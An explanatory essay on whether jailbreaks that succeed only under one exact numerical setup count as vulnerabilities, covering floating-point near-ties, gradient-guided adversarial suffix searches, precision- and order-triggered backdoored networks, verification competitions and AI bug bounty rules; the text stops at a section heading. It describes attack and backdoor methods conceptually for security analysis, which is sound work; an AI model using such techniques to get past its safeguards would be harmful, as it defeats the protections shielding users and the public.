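# Should an attack that works at only one exact numerical configuration count as a vulnerability?

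## How the same model and input can give different results

A fragile attack on an AI model is an input that gets past the model's safeguards in one technical setup but fails in others, even though the text is identical. These models are mostly large language models, programs that continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway. Developers and outside testers search for jailbreaks, a practice called red-teaming, and often report the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of requests on which the attack works.

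Testers examine a model in one setup, and people then use it in many others. A hobbyist may shrink a published model to fit on a laptop. A company that sells access may run the same model on several generations of chips. If a jailbreak works only on the laptop copy, opinions differ on how to classify it. It could be a full vulnerability, because the model did fail and will fail again on that laptop, or it could be noise that belongs in no risk report. It could also count as a less serious vulnerability, or as a more worrying one than an ordinary jailbreak, because the developer's own tests would miss it.

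The disagreement starts from a fact about computer arithmetic: the same numbers, added in a different order, can give a different sum.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers hold most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fixed number of digits. After each addition, the processor rounds the result to a number that the format can hold. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum post that summarises work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the rounded sum. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

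The discrepancies inside a model are smaller. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 brings the total to 1.0043, which is just over halfway from 1 to 1.0078 and so rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer.

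A language model consists largely of matrix multiplications, and every entry in a matrix product is a long sum. Graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum into pieces, work on them in parallel and combine the partial results, so the hardware and software determine the order of addition. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tampered models that misbehave only on chosen chips, gives the example of a 100×100 matrix with 0.01 in every cell. Its squared norm, the sum of the squares of all its entries, is 10,000 times 0.0001, or exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994, and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905, which is sixteen times further from 1. Both chips were working properly, but the software used a different multiplication routine on each, and the routines grouped the terms differently.

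### From batch size to random seed

Several features of a setup change these sums or the numbers that go into them. They appear below roughly from the smallest effect to the largest, though the order varies by model.

Batching is the least visible source of variation. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the shape of the matrices, which changes how the software divides the sums. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a user's result. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that nearly all public model services give inconsistent answers primarily because load, and therefore batch size, varies. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes the variation to batch size when a model runs on a single GPU.

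Changing the batch rarely changes whether a model refuses, according to *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026). In tests of three small models, automated scoring found that the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases when the batch condition changed. A manual check of 63 suspicious cases found only 17 real changes of behaviour, and many of the others were refusals in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, based on a single reviewer's judgments. A follow-up makes it fairly clear that the cause is the order of addition, which can vary with batch size. When Kadadekar reran 55 candidate cases on an H100, 22 flipped again under vLLM, a widely used serving program, but none did with routines that keep the same order at every batch size. Across 15 models, the flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, with 159 flips from compliance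 to refusal and 81 the other way.

The routines are kernels, small GPU programs that each carry out one operation. Vendors' libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication and select among them by matrix shape and chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automated search for the fastest kernel settings on three Nvidia chips. The searches chose the same settings on all three chips for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single chip changed the choice for one shape, because timing noise changed the ranking of settings that were almost equally fast.

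Results can also differ between chips because their matrix multiplication units discard surplus digits in ways that vary by generation and that Nvidia does not officially document. When Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications in FP32 with Nvidia's kernels, none gave identical bits on all three chips, though the largest gap was about five millionths of the output's scale. When they made every chip use the same fixed sequence of standard operations, all seven results matched exactly across the chips.

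Such gaps are negligible for a single multiplication, but they add up over a long answer. Yuan and colleagues ran models in twelve setups that differed only in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They used greedy decoding throughout, which always picks the most probable next token. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, more than 90% of answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics contest varied across the setups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, which is just under three questions.

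The inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates text with it, can change results even more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held the weights, chip, precision and batch size fixed and changed only the engine. A reasoning model's score on school-level mathematics ranged from 61.87% to 78.47%, and its vulnerability to a standard set of jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points. The largest shifts in the mathematics scores came from hidden defaults and had little to do with rounding. One engine, Ollama, inserted an extra start-of-text token and penalised repeated words. Switching off the penalty alone raised the model's score by 11.67 points. An extra token changes the model's input, so an attack that works in one engine and fails in another does not necessarily depend on differences in arithmetic.

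Engines differ in their arithmetic, and even in how they break exact ties. When two tokens have identical scores, the reference software always picks the one with the lower ID number. Pape and colleagues found that another engine, LMDeploy, picked whichever one its parallel threads happened to return.

The number format has a more direct effect because it limits how precisely the model can store any value. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses 10 of them for the fraction while BF16 uses only 7 in exchange for a wider range. Neighbouring numbers in BF16 are therefore eight times further apart at the same scale. INT8 and INT4 store whole numbers, with 256 possible values in INT8 and 16 in INT4, along with a scale factor that converts them back to fractions. Converting a model to such a format is called quantization, and people do it to save memory and cost. Quantization changes the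 model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, whereas batch size, kernel and chip affect only how the computer calculates with them.

Different quantization methods can also change the same weights differently. If a weight is 0.137, a method with levels 0.05 apart stores it as 0.15, while one with levels 0.04 apart stores it as 0.12. Two files labeled INT4 can therefore contain noticeably different models. Many engines expand INT4 weights back to FP16 during multiplication, as Cooper and colleagues describe, but this does not recover the lost digits.

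The last source of variation is the settings that add randomness on purpose. The engine divides each token's score *s* by a temperature *T*, converts the results into probabilities proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), and draws a token at random using those probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a seed fixes the sequence of random draws. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, at four temperatures with five seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got responses with different labels (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) across these runs.

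Larsen's percentages and Kadadekar's 0.16% are not directly comparable. Larsen counts a request as unstable if any one of 20 answers differs, includes changes to or from a partial answer, and uses an AI judge's labels without correcting each by hand. Requests for copyrighted text were also far less stable than the rest. But the gap is more than a hundredfold, and differences in measurement are unlikely to explain all of it.

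### A near-tie at the first token

Most of these numerical shifts have no visible effect, because one token usually leads by a wide margin. But a shift can change the output when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose someone sends a harmful request, and the two most likely first tokens of the response are "I", as in "I can't help with that", and "Sure". The scores below are invented.

| Case | Score of "I" | Score of "Sure" | Greedy decoding gives |
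|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, configuration A | 20.125 | 20.000 | "I" |
| Near-tie, configuration B | 20.000 | 20.125 | "Sure" |
| Clear refusal, configuration A | 24.000 | 17.000 | "I" |

Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Each score in configuration B has therefore moved by the smallest possible step, and that is enough to reverse the choice. In the clear refusal, the two scores are 56 steps apart, so reordering the additions is very unlikely to reverse the choice.

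Real models produce ties this close. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two BF16 runs of the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, while in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The ratio of the first two probabilities is 1.13, which a single BF16 step would produce between scores of the size in the table.

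One changed token then redirects everything after it, because the model uses its own output so far to compute the next token. The most likely continuation is something like "here is how" after "Sure", and "can't" after "I". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, treat the first token as the step at which the model commits to complying or refusing, and compare a model's internal values in different formats at that step. After that step, the two runs are processing different texts. A model can still write "Sure" and decline a sentence later, so changing the first token from "I" to "Sure" makes a harmful answer much more likely but does not guarantee it.

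### How automated search can stop on a tie

Ordinary requests land on near-ties by accident. Attackers have a method that can lead there more often. An adversarial suffix is a string, frequently gibberish, that an automated search produces and that the attacker appends to a request. The search begins with an opening that the attacker would like to see, such as "Sure, here is". It then measures how improbable the model finds that opening after the request and the current suffix. The measure is a loss,

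loss = −log P(desired opening | request + suffix),

and a lower loss means a more willing model. The model's gradients, which estimate how the loss responds to small changes in the input, suggest which tokens to replace. The program tries a number of replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Wang and colleagues describe this scheme and name Greedy Coordinate Gradient as a prominent version of it.

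The search starts from a refusal, with "I" scoring above "Sure", and each round narrows the gap. If the program stops the first time the model complies, the scores have only just crossed, and "Sure" may lead by a single rounding step. The program also judges many candidates close to the boundary, all in one numerical configuration, and among otherwise equal candidates it accepts those that this configuration's rounding happens to push across. There is no particular reason to expect such a suffix to work in other configurations. However, a search that continues past its first success can keep lowering the loss and build up a margin.

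An attacker can also aim for the tie deliberately. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) did this with image classifiers in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*. Their search changes an image to push it towards a different label for each mathematical library, until it reaches the narrow region where the libraries disagree. On a large image dataset, they succeeded in 27% to 100% of attempts, depending on the pair of libraries. Wang and colleagues did the equivalent for jailbreaks, with suffixes that work in one number format and fail in another.

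### Vulnerability, exploit and severity

Whether a suffix that works at only one exact numerical configuration is a vulnerability depends partly on which official definition is used. The CVE Program, the international effort that assigns identifiers to publicly disclosed security flaws, gives its current two-part definition in the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It is also "a set of conditions or behaviors" that permits a breach of a security policy, written or unwritten. The US National Vulnerability Database still has an older wording on its *Vulnerabilities* (2022) page, which describes weaknesses in computational logic that developers typically fix by changing code. The newer wording suits language models better because their refusals come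 from trained weights, not from lines of code.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability* from its own publications. The most common covers a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". Several others include weaknesses that are triggered by accident. The *Vulnerability* page of CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists configuration decisions and environmental changes among the possible causes of vulnerabilities.

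None of these definitions sets a minimum success rate or a minimum number of affected setups, which favours a broad reading. Under the CVE rules, however, behaviour without a security impact should not count, and neither should the mere ability to get around an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Training a model to refuse is arguably an inherently imperfect technique, since nobody expects it to stop every attempt. But those who assign CVE identifiers must not base their decision solely on the fact that a product is AI, and when they cannot reach a clear decision, they should lean towards assigning an identifier.

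A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, such as a model's very slight preference for refusing some class of requests. An exploit is a particular input that takes advantage of the weakness, such as one suffix. Severity is how serious the weakness is, given the harm it allows, the number of systems that have it and the effort an attack requires. IEEE's *Vulnerability* page notes that a vulnerability does no harm by itself. Harm requires an attacker who can exploit it and a way to reach it. An exploit can therefore fail on a given machine even though the weakness is still there, and a real weakness can have low severity.

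### Two kinds of fragility

A configuration-dependent attack works nearly always in some numerical configurations and nearly never in others. A chance-dependent attack works on some random draws in any configuration. The invented near-tie above can be either, depending on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, the model refuses every time in configuration A and complies every time in configuration B. With sampling at temperature 1, and with nearly all the probability on the two openings, "Sure" comes up in about 47% of draws in A and 53% in B, so the configuration makes little difference and the result is mostly chance. Because the classification depends on the decoding method as well as the attack, a report that gives only the text of the attack is incomplete.

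To tell the two apart, a tester can freeze the whole setup, repeat the attack many times, then change one element and repeat again. This is hard on a public service, where the batch size changes with traffic that an outsider cannot see, so an attack that depends strictly on batch size will look random. Something similar may explain why, in Larsen's tests, between 5% and 12% of requests changed label across five seeds at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Larsen attributes this to floating-point effects and inconsistency in the AI judge.

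For example, a developer tests and releases a model in BF16, and someone converts it to INT4 to run it on cheaper hardware. A tester sends the same harmful prompt to both copies, using the same chip, engine and batch size, and greedy decoding to rule out chance. The BF16 copy always refuses, while the INT4 copy always gives a full answer. The coarser weights cause the difference. These results don't show how close the BF16 copy came to answering. Its scores for "I" and "Sure" could have been one rounding step apart, at 20.125 and 20.000, or much further apart, since converting to INT4 can shift a score by far more than one step.

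## The view that one reproducible failure is enough

On the strictest view, the INT4 copy in the last example shows that the model has a vulnerability, even though the BF16 copy refuses. A claim such as "this model does not help people build weapons" covers every input users may send and every setup they may run the model in, so one harmful answer in one permitted setup makes it false. The failure has to be reproducible, because otherwise nobody could rule out a mistake in the test, but it doesn't have to be frequent or widespread. The NIST and CERT/CC definitions fit this view, since they set no minimum success rate.

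The best support for this view comes from neural-network verification, where researchers try to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. A single counterexample disproves that claim. Some counterexamples exist only because of rounding, so these researchers have already had to decide whether to count them.

### What a robustness proof guarantees

Most of this work concerns image classifiers, networks that give every possible label a score and pick the label with the highest one. The margin of an image *x* is

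margin(*x*) = score of the original label − highest score of any other label.

A network is robust at an image *x*₀ if the margin stays above zero for every image that differs from *x*₀ by at most ε in each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, each pixel may get lighter or darker by up to 0.1, independently of the others.

No tester could try all these images. A verifier is a program that calculates whether the margin can reach zero anywhere in the permitted region. A complete verifier finds the smallest margin in the region and certifies the image if that margin is positive. Even a margin of 0.0000001 is enough, provided that the calculation describes the network people actually run.

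Most verifiers treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this makes some of the proofs false. They trained two small networks, one on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs, and took 32 images per network that the complete verifier MIPVerify had certified. They then attacked each image in five implementations of convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. All five come with the PyTorch library and would give identical results in exact arithmetic.

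To attack an implementation, Jia and Rinard first dimmed the image until the verifier only just certified it. They then used the verifier to find the image in the permitted region with the smallest margin. Finally, they made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that image, ran the implementation on each result, and kept the changes that lowered the margin. If the margin fell below zero, the implementation had misclassified an image that, according to the proof, it could not misclassify.

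This worked in 82 of 320 cases. In 18 of them, the verifier's own smallest-margin image was already misclassified before any random changes. The other attempts failed because the verifier ran out of time or its arithmetic differed too much from the implementation's, so 82 is not an upper limit. The success rate depended heavily on the implementation. The attack succeeded on 32 of 64 images against a fast GPU method with relatively large rounding errors, but on only 8 against plain matrix multiplication on the same GPU.

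Jia and Rinard observed that "each implementation has its own adversarial images", and they ran a separate search for each implementation. A list of failing images is therefore specific to both the network and the implementation. On the strict view, this is a reason to take every entry seriously, because a clean result on one implementation doesn't rule out failures on the others.

They also proved that near-ties are unavoidable in any continuous network that robustly gives different labels to two inputs. The smallest margin around an input changes continuously as the input changes. It is positive at one of the two inputs and negative at the other, so between them it takes arbitrarily small positive values. Better training can move these near-ties but cannot remove them. The proof doesn't carry over directly to language models, because text changes in whole tokens and there may be no prompt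 exactly where the near-tie would be.

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of leaving a safety buffer, for example by checking the network at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the buffer is large enough. They did find that a conservative verifier helps. CROWN, which deliberately overestimates how far a network's scores can move, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. But when they chose the network's weights themselves, they could make CROWN certify a network that then failed in all five implementations.

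### Why the ideal network is the wrong target

Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this isn't enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its certificates are always true of the ideal network with exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they are always true of the network as it runs on real machines. A verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

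The proof needs only a sum of three numbers. In a 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 and 1 first and then 16,777,216 gives 16,777,218, but starting with 16,777,216 and adding 1 twice gives 16,777,216, because each addition rounds back down. A careful verifier keeps a lower and an upper bound on every result and rounds them outward. If it adds in the first order, no rounding occurs and both bounds equal 16,777,218. These bounds are correct for the ideal network, but they exclude the result from a machine that adds in the second order.

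Szász and colleagues then built this discrepancy into a digit classifier. They added a neuron that calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. When the result is 0, a circuit shifts the scores by one position, so nearly every digit gets the wrong label. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. A second network worked in 32-bit arithmetic and failed in 64-bit.

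Three more networks, Order1 to Order3, respond to the order in which numbers are added. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight setups on one desktop computer, using PyTorch and Flux, a library for the programming language Julia.

| Library and chip | Images per batch | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 1 | Triggered | Normal | Normal |
| PyTorch, GPU | 1 | Triggered | Normal | Normal |
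| Flux, CPU | 1 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Flux, GPU | 1 | Triggered | Triggered | Normal |
| PyTorch, CPU | 10 | Triggered | Normal | Normal |
| PyTorch, GPU | 10 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Flux, CPU | 10 | Triggered | Normal | Normal |
| Flux, GPU | 10 | Normal | Normal | Normal |

Changing only the batch size could turn the planted behaviour on or off. Increasing it from one image to ten made Order1 behave normally in PyTorch on the GPU and fail in Flux on the CPU. Someone who tested Order2 in seven of these eight setups could have missed the problem.

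Verifiers did little better. Szász and colleagues tried ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test digits, and all ten missed the precision-triggered network. MIPVerify, for instance, certified 97 of the 100 images, even though the network gets almost everything wrong in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten configurations detected Order1, but six missed Order2 and all ten missed Order3.

Order3 never misbehaved in any of the eight setups, because very few orders of addition trigger it. Szász and colleagues still consider it unsafe because nobody can list all the orders that a complex system might use. Their position goes further than the view in this section, which requires at least one reproducible failure. They are right about a proof that is supposed to hold on any machine, but Order3 will never harm anyone if no machine ever adds in an order that triggers it.

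Somebody had to plant the failures in this experiment, and the very large weights that produce them are easy to spot, as Szász and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that a certificate for the ideal network can be worthless for the deployed one, but not how often ordinary networks fail this way.

### Images that two libraries label differently

Möller and colleagues attacked networks that nobody had tampered with, using differences between linear algebra libraries, the collections of matrix routines that PyTorch and similar programs rely on. They compared six libraries, including Intel's MKL, Apple's Accelerate and Nvidia's cuBLAS, two at a time. For each pair, they searched for an image that would get its true label on one library and a randomly chosen wrong label on the other.

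Jia and Rinard's changes were far too small to save in an ordinary image file, which stores 256 levels of brightness per colour. Möller and colleagues rounded their images to these levels during the search, so anyone could save and upload the results. On pictures of clothing, the search succeeded for 16% to 24% of starting images, depending on the pair of libraries. On small colour photographs, it succeeded for 9% to 18% when both libraries ran on CPUs and for 95% or 96% when one was cuBLAS, which runs on GPUs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rates were at most 44% with two CPU libraries and 100% with cuBLAS. Möller and colleagues attribute the gap to convolution code, which the CPU setups appear to share, while the GPU uses its own.

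When Möller and colleagues made tiny random changes to the images they had found, the libraries usually still disagreed. The regions of disagreement seldom extended beyond 100 rounding steps for pairs of CPU libraries, but with cuBLAS the largest reached about 100,000. For a bright pixel, that is roughly one and a half of the 256 brightness levels.

Ordinary attacks rarely land in these pockets. A standard search for adversarial images, which only tries to fool the classifier, produced no library-dependent images on the clothing data or between CPU libraries, and produced them in 1.76% of attempts when one library was cuBLAS. So high success rates require an attacker who targets differences between the libraries and, in these experiments, has full access to the model and both libraries.

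The images show that the choice of library can change a model's answers. Developers assume it doesn't whenever they test on one machine and deploy on another. The images don't refute a robustness proof, because there was none here. Developers can also do something about the problem. Möller and colleagues added a small amount of noise to each input, calculated from the input and a secret key, so that an attacker could no longer target a pocket. The attack's success rate fell to zero in most comparisons and to 0.69% in the worst. This favours calling the weakness a vulnerability, since there is something specific to fix.

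### What one failure refutes

The counterexample argument is very strong against a claim of proof, but verification researchers don't treat all counterexamples alike. The annual competition for neural network verification tools gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) explains that when tools disagree, the burden of proof lies with the tool that reports a violation. If its counterexample is valid, that tool wins the dispute, no matter how many others have certified the property.

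For several years, the organisers of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small numerical tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property, another could refute it, and both could receive credit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the new rule in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers rerun each submitted input on a CPU with fixed software versions. If the input violates the property exactly, it counts as a refutation. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't count against a tool that certified the property. Ladner and colleagues admit that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on numerical details, and that fixing the software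 versions makes the verdict reproducible but not independent of the implementation.

So a failure in one exact configuration can refute a claim if everyone knows beforehand which configurations the claim covers. Jia and Rinard ask for verification results to come with a statement of which implementations they cover, and a developer could do the same. If the claim is "this model refuses such requests in BF16 on our own service", the INT4 failure does not refute it. If the developer publishes the weights and says only that the model refuses, the claim is much broader, and a failure in one INT4 copy on a laptop is enough to refute it.

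Taken literally, though, the universal standard is useless for comparing language models that sample their tokens. Szász and colleagues define the output of a random system as the set of all results with a probability above zero, and require every one of them to be safe. That is reasonable for a classifier whose result varies only with the order of addition. But unless the engine cuts off unlikely tokens, sampling gives every harmful text some chance of appearing, so every model fails on every request.

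Most safety claims about language models are claims of low risk. Suppose a developer says that fewer than one in a thousand harmful requests gets a harmful answer on its service. One suffix that works on one chip doesn't contradict that claim. Nobody has proved that these models always refuse harmful requests, so another failure is unsurprising. Yuan and colleagues found near-ties even in ordinary mathematics questions, and someone who searches for them deliberately can expect to find more. If every such input counted as a separate vulnerability, the total would mostly measure how much computing time the testers had.

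Rounding failures can also be real but have almost no practical importance. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that works in exact arithmetic. It certifies an image if the margin is larger than a safe overestimate of how much the margin could change within the permitted distance. Murray found counterexamples for all three image classifiers tested, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The standard distances for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3, and a search at those distances, starting from the certified test images, found no counterexamples.

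Murray then tampered with the digit classifier's weights so that it added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and cancelled it out at the next step. This has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the huge intermediate values make the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search now refuted 24 of those certificates at the standard distance. After similar changes to the other two networks, it refuted 204 and 370.

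The tiny counterexamples and the serious ones have the same cause, and an attacker who controls the weights can turn one into the other. This is the best reason to record a failure that looks too small to matter, since anyone who had dismissed the tiny ones as noise would have had no reason to check whether they could be made serious. Murray then built a certifier that subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin, and it rejected every known counterexample. It also lowered the share of images that could be certified, from 95.74% to 95.50% for the digit classifier and from 46.12% to 18.90% for the colour photographs, though extra measurements recovered about half of that second loss. The method certifies nothing in FP16, and BF16 is even less precise.

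A known failure should therefore be recorded even when it refutes no claim. One entry can describe the weakness (the vulnerability) and include a few inputs that demonstrate it (the exploits), so there is no need for an entry for every failing string. The entry must specify the weights, number format, chip, engine, batch size and decoding settings, or the next tester won't be able to reproduce the failure. For the INT4 model, it should also include the fact that the BF16 copy refused the same prompt, so that nobody closes the report after failing to reproduce it in BF16.

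## The view that only attacks that survive ordinary conditions count

On this view, a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability only if it works under the conditions an attacker will actually meet, because reviewing and fixing failures takes resources. On a public service, those conditions are whichever chip handles the request and whatever batch size other users' traffic produces. A jailbreak that doesn't work on a given server does no harm there. A failure in the INT4 copy still counts if thousands of people run that file, because INT4 is then an ordinary condition. It doesn't count if it also requires one laptop's exact chip and engine version.

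Developers who act on something like this view make the best case for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, focuses its strongest protections on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past the safeguards on many different requests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) bases this focus on advice from biosecurity experts, who told the company that a model could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons mostly by helping with slow processes that "require repeated interactions". These projects take a lot of skill and often fail, so someone attempting one would need answers to many questions, including follow-ups that they couldn't plan in advance. A suffix tuned to one request in one numerical configuration would answer only one of those questions.

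This argument is strong for weapons projects but weaker where a single output can do the damage, such as the details of an unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic accepts this limit in its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which lets graders raise a rating because of a severe output even if the technique is "narrow or unreliable".

A dispute in June 2026 showed that the response to a minor finding can harm ordinary users. After learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models for all users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for a recall, and that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. According to Anthropic's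 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic complained that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers little, but did not claim it was fragile. Still, the argument about the burden of safeguards also applies to fragile attacks. If every suffix that worked on one chip led to a stricter filter, ordinary users would face more restrictions to guard against attacks that almost never work.

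### What real attackers use

Security researchers had this argument before language models became widespread. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued that academic work on attacking machine-learning systems had drifted away from what criminals do. Researchers were publishing elaborate gradient-guided searches, while real attackers used simple tricks. One case study examined phishing pages that had escaped a commercial detector, some of which blurred or cropped a company's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted researchers to describe attackers more precisely and to account for what an attack costs.

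The argument counts especially against fragile attacks, because they take more work to find deliberately than ordinary jailbreaks. The attacker has to search for a near-tie and then know or guess the target's configuration. Someone who can get the same answer by rewording the request has no reason to do that extra work.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade such a system. Outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it, so changes that need no knowledge of the model are more practical.

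Those obstacles are much lower for many language models. Anyone can download a model with published weights, compute its gradients and query it as often as they like, and the target model can run on the attacker's own laptop. An attacker doesn't strictly need gradients, either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues, in reply to Apruzzese and colleagues, that an attacker could use fuzzing, which means trying many random changes and keeping the best. This would resemble Greedy Coordinate Gradient, but with candidates picked at random. The paper assumes attackers could do this and gives no example of one who has.

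More recent evidence supports part of the original argument. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Neither example involves a search for rounding errors. The essay also mentions research in which combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. While such jailbreaks are available, a fragile one is a poor choice for most attackers.

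The lack of known cases is much better evidence about public services than about private copies. A company can monitor its own traffic and may notice repeated prompts with strange suffixes. Nobody monitors a model on a laptop, so a successful attack there would probably leave no record.

### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to break their models' safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first "universal jailbreaking prompt to successfully answer all five bio safety questions". The prompt had to work from a clean chat, without triggering moderation, in one product, Codex Desktop. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required ten answers, and also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten with several prompts. The 2026 terms did not include that second award.

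In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must now defeat a "predefined biosafety challenge" on GPT-5.6. The public announcement does not give the number of questions or a minimum success rate.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections, in which an attacker hijacks someone else's AI agent by planting text, for example on a web page. For a prompt injection to qualify, "the behavior must be reproducible at least 50% of the time" (OpenAI, 2026).

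Anthropic's wording is less exact. When it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks related to weapons, Anthropic (2025) defined one as a vulnerability that "consistently bypasses Claude's safety measures across many topics". The ongoing bounty that replaced this contest uses a set of test queries, but Anthropic's public description omits the number. In an earlier prototype test with 183 participants, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten forbidden queries. Anthropic's general bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company's May 2026 policy invites people to email them "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue".

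"Universal" in these rules refers to the range of questions. Neither company asks participants to show that a prompt works on several chips or in several number formats. But participants can't choose the server, so a winning prompt has to work despite any variation it encounters on the company's service.

A long list of questions can still filter out unreliable attacks. Suppose a prompt works on any one question with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the participant gets one try at each. The chance of clearing *n* questions is

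P(all *n* answered) = *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per question | Five questions | Ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's move from ten questions to five therefore made its contest much easier to win with an attack that depends on chance. The filter also depends on allowing only one try. The GPT-5.5 terms require a clean chat but don't specify how many a participant may open. With unlimited restarts, a participant using the 50% prompt would clear all five questions after about 32 attempts on average.

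The 50% rule for prompt injections has a similar gap. An injection might always work on a third of OpenAI's servers and never on the rest. It would fail the rule if OpenAI averaged the results across all its servers, but it would work every time for a researcher whose requests all reached the susceptible third. A minimum success rate means little for a configuration-dependent attack unless the rule also specifies which setups to test.

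The bounties only weakly support the claim that other attacks don't count, because a company can decline to pay for a finding and still consider it a flaw. OpenAI says it may give smaller awards for partial wins, and Anthropic accepts unpaid reports of jailbreaks that its general bounty excludes.

### Using brittleness as a defence

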